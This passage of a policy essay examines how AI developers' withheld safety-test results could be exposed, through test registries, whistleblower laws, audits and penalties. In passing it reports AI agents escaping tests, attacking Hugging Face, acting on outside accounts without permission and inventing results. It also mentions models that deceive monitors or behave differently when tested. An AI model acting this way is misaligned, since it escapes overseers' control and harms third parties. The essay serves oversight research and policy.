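LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It added that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, an advantage that would then shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

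The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the higher of two identical copies would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 by about 21. More votes shrink both the margins and the overstatement, so LMArena is right that the effect fades on a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes. Developers usually publish the results in a safety report only once, so no later data corrects an overstatement there.

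Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. LMArena offered only to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, and only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Meta's entry also showed why the exact version matters. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

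### What developers' safety reports omit

Nobody has produced a similar count of unreported safety tests, because developers run the tests on their own computers. Researchers can only check whether safety reports contain enough detail to expose selective reporting, and most reports do not.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, they found seven that no report met. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

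A test's format can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report on o3, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test where the model chose one answer to each question, so o3 appeared no more capable. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement, though OpenAI probably did not choose the easier format to hide it, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report.

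*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found similar gaps in about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). It found no link to a plan registered in advance for any benchmark, though some of its sources may have had nowhere to record one. Where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test and the developers supplied none.

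Safety benchmarks did better in that their results rarely came from the developer alone. However, developers also use private tests that nobody else can run. The Claude Opus 4 report covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example to show whether they tested recall or planning.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examined whether publications disclosed the testers' budget, meaning the limits on how much they did to draw out a model's abilities. Its registered prediction was that system cards would disclose this more often than academic papers on benchmarks. System cards disclosed it less often, by 21 percentage points, although the comparison rests on few organisations. Readers can see that the prediction failed because it was already on record.

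*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely reported safety test results from both before and after adding safeguards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety, and called advance registration "virtually non-existent" in the field.

Outside research has biases too, since an academic who fails to find a way past a model's safeguards may have no paper to publish. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating either academic papers on attacks or developers' safety reports as an unbiased census, and recommends registering the methods of both in advance.

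### A registry entry for one test

A useful registry entry would fix in advance every choice that could change the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary reporting standard, already covers many of these details. Its reporting items include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the developer registered in advance the conditions for changing its conclusion.

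Suppose a developer registers this test on March 2:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version the company proposes to release, identified by a code computed from its weights |
| Question | Can the model correct mistakes in virology procedures as well as an expert can? |
| Method | 200 private questions; the model must select every correct answer; safeguards off; web search on; ten runs |
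| Failure threshold | An average of 40 per cent or more, the score of a group of experts |
| Dates | Test from March 9 to 13; result due by March 27 |
| Result | Blank until the company submits it |

The model averages 46 per cent, so it fails. In April the company wants to publish a report calling it safe. The registry would make some ways of doing that much riskier than others:

| What the company does | What an outsider could detect |
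|---|---|
| Raises the threshold to 50 per cent | The registered threshold was 40 |
| Reports a version that scored 37 per cent and releases the one that scored 46 | The code for the reported version does not match the code for the released one |
| Lets the model choose a single answer | The format has changed, so the registered threshold no longer applies |
| Reports only the three lowest runs | Seven runs are missing |
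| Leaves the test out of its report | The result is overdue |
| Runs the test in February, then registers a threshold of 50 per cent | Nothing |
| Writes poor prompts so that the model does badly | Nothing, unless the entry specifies the prompts and the effort spent on them |

An outsider would need access to the released model's weights, or a trusted inspector who had it, to detect the swapped version. The company may have good reasons to change its plan, such as discovering that 20 of the questions have wrong answers. It could then file a dated amendment that explains the change and gives the score under both the original and amended plans.

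The threshold may be the hardest field to fill in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies. Every company scored below 25 per cent on how clearly it defined the risk it would tolerate, and many policies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The paper also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. A registry would preserve the old wording, but it would not give outsiders a number to check where a company had written only "severe".

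### Who has tried registration

No widely used registry of AI safety tests appears to exist. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most complete proposal for one. Evaluators would deposit their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then add a final report explaining any departures from the plan. The deposit could be public or open only to selected reviewers. The paper demonstrates the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical one. These examples show that the protocol's forms can describe many kinds of test, but not that a developer under commercial pressure would fill them in honestly.

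According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that registering its evaluation plans in advance sped up its work while maintaining quality. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) also recommends the practice.

One small company has built a public registry, which its founder describes in a funding appeal on Manifund, *PRML*. The evaluator writes the threshold, the dataset and other details in a file, and software turns the file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An independent service stamps the hash with the time. Anyone who has the file can later check that it existed before the test and that nobody has changed it since.

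The founder describes adoption as "close to zero". He will stop developing the project unless, by February 2027, he finds a paying customer, an organisation that requires these receipts, or an established testing tool that includes them. He read 29 case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. An assurance firm objected that its own assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. The founder calls this the strongest objection so far, because it may reduce the need for a separate way to check.

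Academic researchers have shown that registering a test in advance is technically easy. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a team that in March 2026 registered its method and a rule for choosing future models. The team then tested six models released later, so it could not have adjusted the method to suit their results. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) records a plan that researchers sealed in October, to be opened in January 2027, though they opened it early. By contrast, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) acknowledges that file dates from the researchers' own computer cannot prove when they wrote their plans.

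### How AI tests differ from drug trials

A drug company cannot easily run a trial in secret and register it afterwards, because trials take months or years and patients, doctors and hospitals know about them. An AI developer can run a test overnight, read the result, and register the test the next morning. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers' feedback would discourage late registration, since even a small change to the plan would make the existing result unusable. Registering before the model is ready would work better, as would having an outside body write the questions and keep them until the day of the test.

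AI tests are also far more numerous. Engineers may test a model every few hours during training to see whether a change helped, and much of this work is exploratory. Requiring developers to register every test would make the important ones hard to find and discourage the open-ended searches most likely to find something unexpected. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* raises a related objection, that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when researchers only want good predictions. That freedom is less necessary in a safety test used to decide whether a product is fit for release.

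Drug companies registered trials partly because leading journals would not otherwise publish them. AI developers don't need a journal to sell a model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI conference set its own conditions, but a company could avoid them by putting its report on its website. The pressure would have to come from someone the developer needs, such as a large customer, an insurer or a government.

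Publishing an AI test can also spoil it in a way that doesn't apply to drug trials. Once the questions are online, they may enter the next model's training data, and that model can then score well by remembering the answers. Some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. Reed and colleagues note that readers can learn a good deal from a single redacted example while the rest stays private.

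Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so even a perfectly registered test may miss the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to recognise tests.

### Sealed entries for the tests that matter

Sealing the entries would avoid most of the problems of publication. The developer would give a regulator the full plan and later the full result. The public would see only an index listing the developer, the general subject, the dates and whether the developer had submitted the result. The EU's AI Office could perhaps hold such a registry, since companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to send it their safety frameworks.

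A hash alone would not prevent selective reporting, because a company could register ten hashes for ten thresholds and later reveal only the file that suited its result. The index would have to show all ten, and the company would have to account for each one. Someone at the regulator would also have to read the files, or developers could submit empty documents, as some sponsors of European drug trials did.

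A public index could itself reveal sensitive information. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* notes that researchers should not have to publish dangerous results, but that registering a study and then publishing nothing may tell outsiders too much. If results were sealed, the index would record "result received" whether the news was good or bad, so silence would no longer be a clue.

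To keep the number of entries manageable, a law could require developers to register only the tests they rely on to decide whether to release a model. Carro and colleagues similarly distinguish tests that track progress during development from tests of the final model. If a developer ran 3,000 tests on a model and based its release decision on 25, it would file 25 entries.

Some dangers arise before public release, though. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing before public release, because staff may already be using the model by then. The rule should therefore also require developers to file a separate set of entries before they let employees use a model widely.

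The developer would still decide which tests count, and could call an alarming result exploratory after seeing it. To limit this, it could be required to list the tests that count before running any of them on the model. It would also have to report to the regulator, as a hazard finding, any other test result that crossed a registered threshold. Outsiders could not tell if the company withheld such a result, because an unregistered test leaves no gap in the index.

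## How withheld findings come to light

A regulator cannot see a report that nobody filed, so someone else usually has to find the withheld result first. The chemical and medical cases came out by several routes:

| Route | What it exposed |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits that opened company files | DuPont's PFOA data, Merrell's altered MER/29 graph, GSK's unfavourable paroxetine trials |
| Criminal investigations | SmithKline's late reports on Selacryn and Lilly's missing ones on Oraflex |
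| An offer of leniency | Overdue studies from 123 chemical companies |
| A company's own review after an enforcement case | DuPont's 176 rat studies |
| Inspections | BD's late device reports |
| Outside researchers and journal editors | Unpublished antidepressant trials, overdue trial results, the heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article |
| Reporters | Philips's backlog of reports about breathing machines |
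| Employees | Meta's internal research |

Most of these withheld findings came to light after the product was on sale, and often after it had hurt people. The same could happen with AI developers' findings, because several of the ways that withheld findings come to light work badly for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Lawsuits, inspections and leniency

Lawsuits exposed some of the worst cases, but a lawsuit requires someone with a legal claim. If a developer finds that its model can help novices make a virus, nobody can sue until someone uses the model to cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The bill would bring more company files into court, but still only after people had been harmed.

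Inspectors can uncover withheld findings before anyone is harmed, but California's SB 53 sets up no routine inspections of AI developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases.

A state could also copy EPA's 1991 programme and charge developers a small fixed sum for each overdue report they find in their own records. Developers could search their records more easily than chemical companies could, because AI models can read computer logs. But the chemical companies accepted EPA's offer because EPA had promised to pursue them, and they faced a much larger fine if they refused. A developer that expects neither a large fine nor an investigation has no reason to accept such an offer.

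### Victims and outside researchers

The attack on Hugging Face came to light partly because it left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face published a notice about the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, cites the notice in a letter to OpenAI. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on an OpenAI model had twice interacted without permission with real outside accounts and services during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found another incident.

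In the German website incident, outside researchers also found nearly 20,000 posts from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, according to a letter to the company from Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew of the activity by June and cut off the agents' access.

Such incidents are not rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions users did not want. But outsiders mostly see what reaches the internet, so they have no way to detect a model that lies to its developer on the company's own servers.

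Outsiders also cannot make a company hand over records. Casar asked OpenAI for its logs on August 10. The company replied on August 31, pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and the work of METR and Redwood Research. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs.

### Whom California's whistleblower rules protect

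Employees may be the only people who know about a dangerous result that their company has not disclosed. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it.

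Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that the company must give the employee who reported a monthly update and its officers and directors a quarterly summary. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised annual reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

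Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the law's internal channel and the duty to tell staff their rights, but finds the protections inadequate overall. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, writes that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

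An engineer who works on making a model run faster might notice in its logs that it has been deceiving its monitors. Because the engineer is not responsible for safety incidents, SB 53's special protection probably would not apply. A safety researcher who saw the same logs would qualify, but would still have to connect the deception to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or to a breach of SB 53. Limiting protection to safety staff concentrates it on the people most likely to understand a finding, but also makes it depend on job descriptions, which the developer writes.

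### Federal whistleblower bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for protection. It would cover AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes its own whistleblower protections. In August all three were still proposals.

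*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to show why the standard for whistleblower protection matters. If an employee had warned the government beforehand that OpenAI's agents might escape, most state laws would not have protected them, because those laws cover only reports of a legal violation and none had yet occurred. Grassley's bill would have protected the employee if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

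According to the same article, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

For an employee who knows of a withheld finding, a protected route to a government office would be more useful than a large audience. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, posted warnings about AI that reached 100 million people, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then invited him to a hearing, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports. But Coxon was warning about the race to build ever more powerful AI. A regulator looking for a withheld finding needs to know which test was run, on what date, and with what result.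 An employee who posted those details could expose trade secrets or help an attacker.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The dismissals became public on October 1, five weeks after METR published its findings.

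OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the firings to METR or the attack.

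The researchers give a different account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave this reason only orally. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang says the company cited access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni, who was working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

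In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

Outsiders cannot check either account. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers know what managers told them but may not know everything the investigation found. Companies need rules about who may share technical secrets, and Wang's case involves conduct that could break an ordinary company policy. Still, when a company removes the person who answered an outside investigator's questions and does not explain why, colleagues may reasonably decide to answer fewer questions.

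SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if Korbak's account is right, because the law does not list METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who reports a danger to the attorney general is protected, but one who reports it to an investigator the company invited may not be. Laws that require audits should also protect employees who answer auditors honestly.

### What auditors would need to see

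Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An early draft of California's SB 53 would also have required outside audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. The final version requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators.

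Without such a law, the developer sets the terms of an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms at OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked there for six days in total. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

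Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, accuses OpenAI of restricting the audit to a single week of data. But METR says the agreed period was longer, although nearly all the records it reviewed came from the last week. According to METR, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR also says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

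METR did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and to its credit, it acknowledges that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings. But an auditor who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient, and a legal requirement would weaken that reason.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more, including models' inner workings, records of the company's computer use, internal decisions and interviews with staff. That access could expose results that a registry misses. Suppose a developer has registered 25 safety tests on a new model and submitted 25 results, but an auditor finds 31 test runs of similar size in the computing records. The developer must then explain the other six, which may be harmless practice runs or failures the developer withheld.

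Their proposal sorts audits into four levels by how far readers can trust them. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An Illinois audit in 2028 may therefore catch a careless developer more easily than one determined to hide something.

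Companies can also choose lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an official body to oversee the auditors. California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

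An auditor can check whether a company's own statements are true without telling it how to build a model. Some experts would start with less, and AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against a fixed list of tests, but not against this kind of audit.

In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues take a middle position in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They advise California to strengthen its pool of evaluators and decide early how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also warn that the state will have to respond if AI begins to automate AI research fully. Their approach depends on government bodies actually checking the claims, because without that it rests only on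 trust in the companies.

### How much a hidden finding could cost

The maximum fines are small compared with the largest developers' revenue. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year in late November, or about $95,000 a minute.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | How long OpenAI takes to earn it |
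|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | About 10 minutes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million for each day of a violation | About 20 minutes of each day |

The RAISE figure comes from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

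A company deciding whether to hide a finding would also consider its chance of being caught. Suppose that reporting a finding would delay a product and cost $10 million in profit. The developer hides it for 100 days and has a 5 per cent chance of discovery. If California treats this as one violation, the expected penalty is:

0.05 × $1 million = $50,000

Under the federal bill, the maximum would be 100 × $2 million, or $200 million, so the expected penalty is:

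0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

Companies rarely pay the maximum, though. DuPont paid about a twentieth of the maximum for its most serious count. A similar reduction would cut the $200 million to $10 million.

| Chance of discovery | SB 53 | Federal bill, full penalty | Federal bill, a twentieth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $20 million | $1 million |
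| 50% | $500,000 | $100 million | $5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $200 million | $10 million |

The company saves money by hiding the finding if the expected penalty is below $10 million. Under SB 53, that is true even if discovery is certain. Under the federal bill, a 5 per cent chance of discovery could deter the company if the judge imposed the full penalty, but discovery would have to be nearly certain if the judge gave the same discount DuPont received.

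Doubling the chance of discovery raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does. It also means the regulator learns of twice as many hidden findings, whereas a larger fine does not reveal the findings that companies still hide. Discovery can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, which may cost a large developer far more than the fine.

### Who would read the reports

California sends its AI incident reports to Cal OES, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The number of AI specialists at the agency and its budget for this work don't appear to be public. It has hired at least one person with relevant experience, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the agency is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it watches.

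The federal bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. In June the House science committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money.

A report takes little time to read, especially when the law asks only for a "short and plain statement", but checking it can be very expensive. METR's team had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Five such investigations a year, at the same $400,000 each, would cost $2 million in computing alone, unless the law made developers provide free access to their models.

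Few incidents would need that much work. An agency could read every report when it arrived, ask for logs in the more serious cases and send certified auditors to investigate the worst. It would still need several people who could judge how much scrutiny each case needed. EPA stopped publishing chemical warnings for three years after one employee retired, and an AI office that relied on one or two specialists could lose them to a developer at any time.
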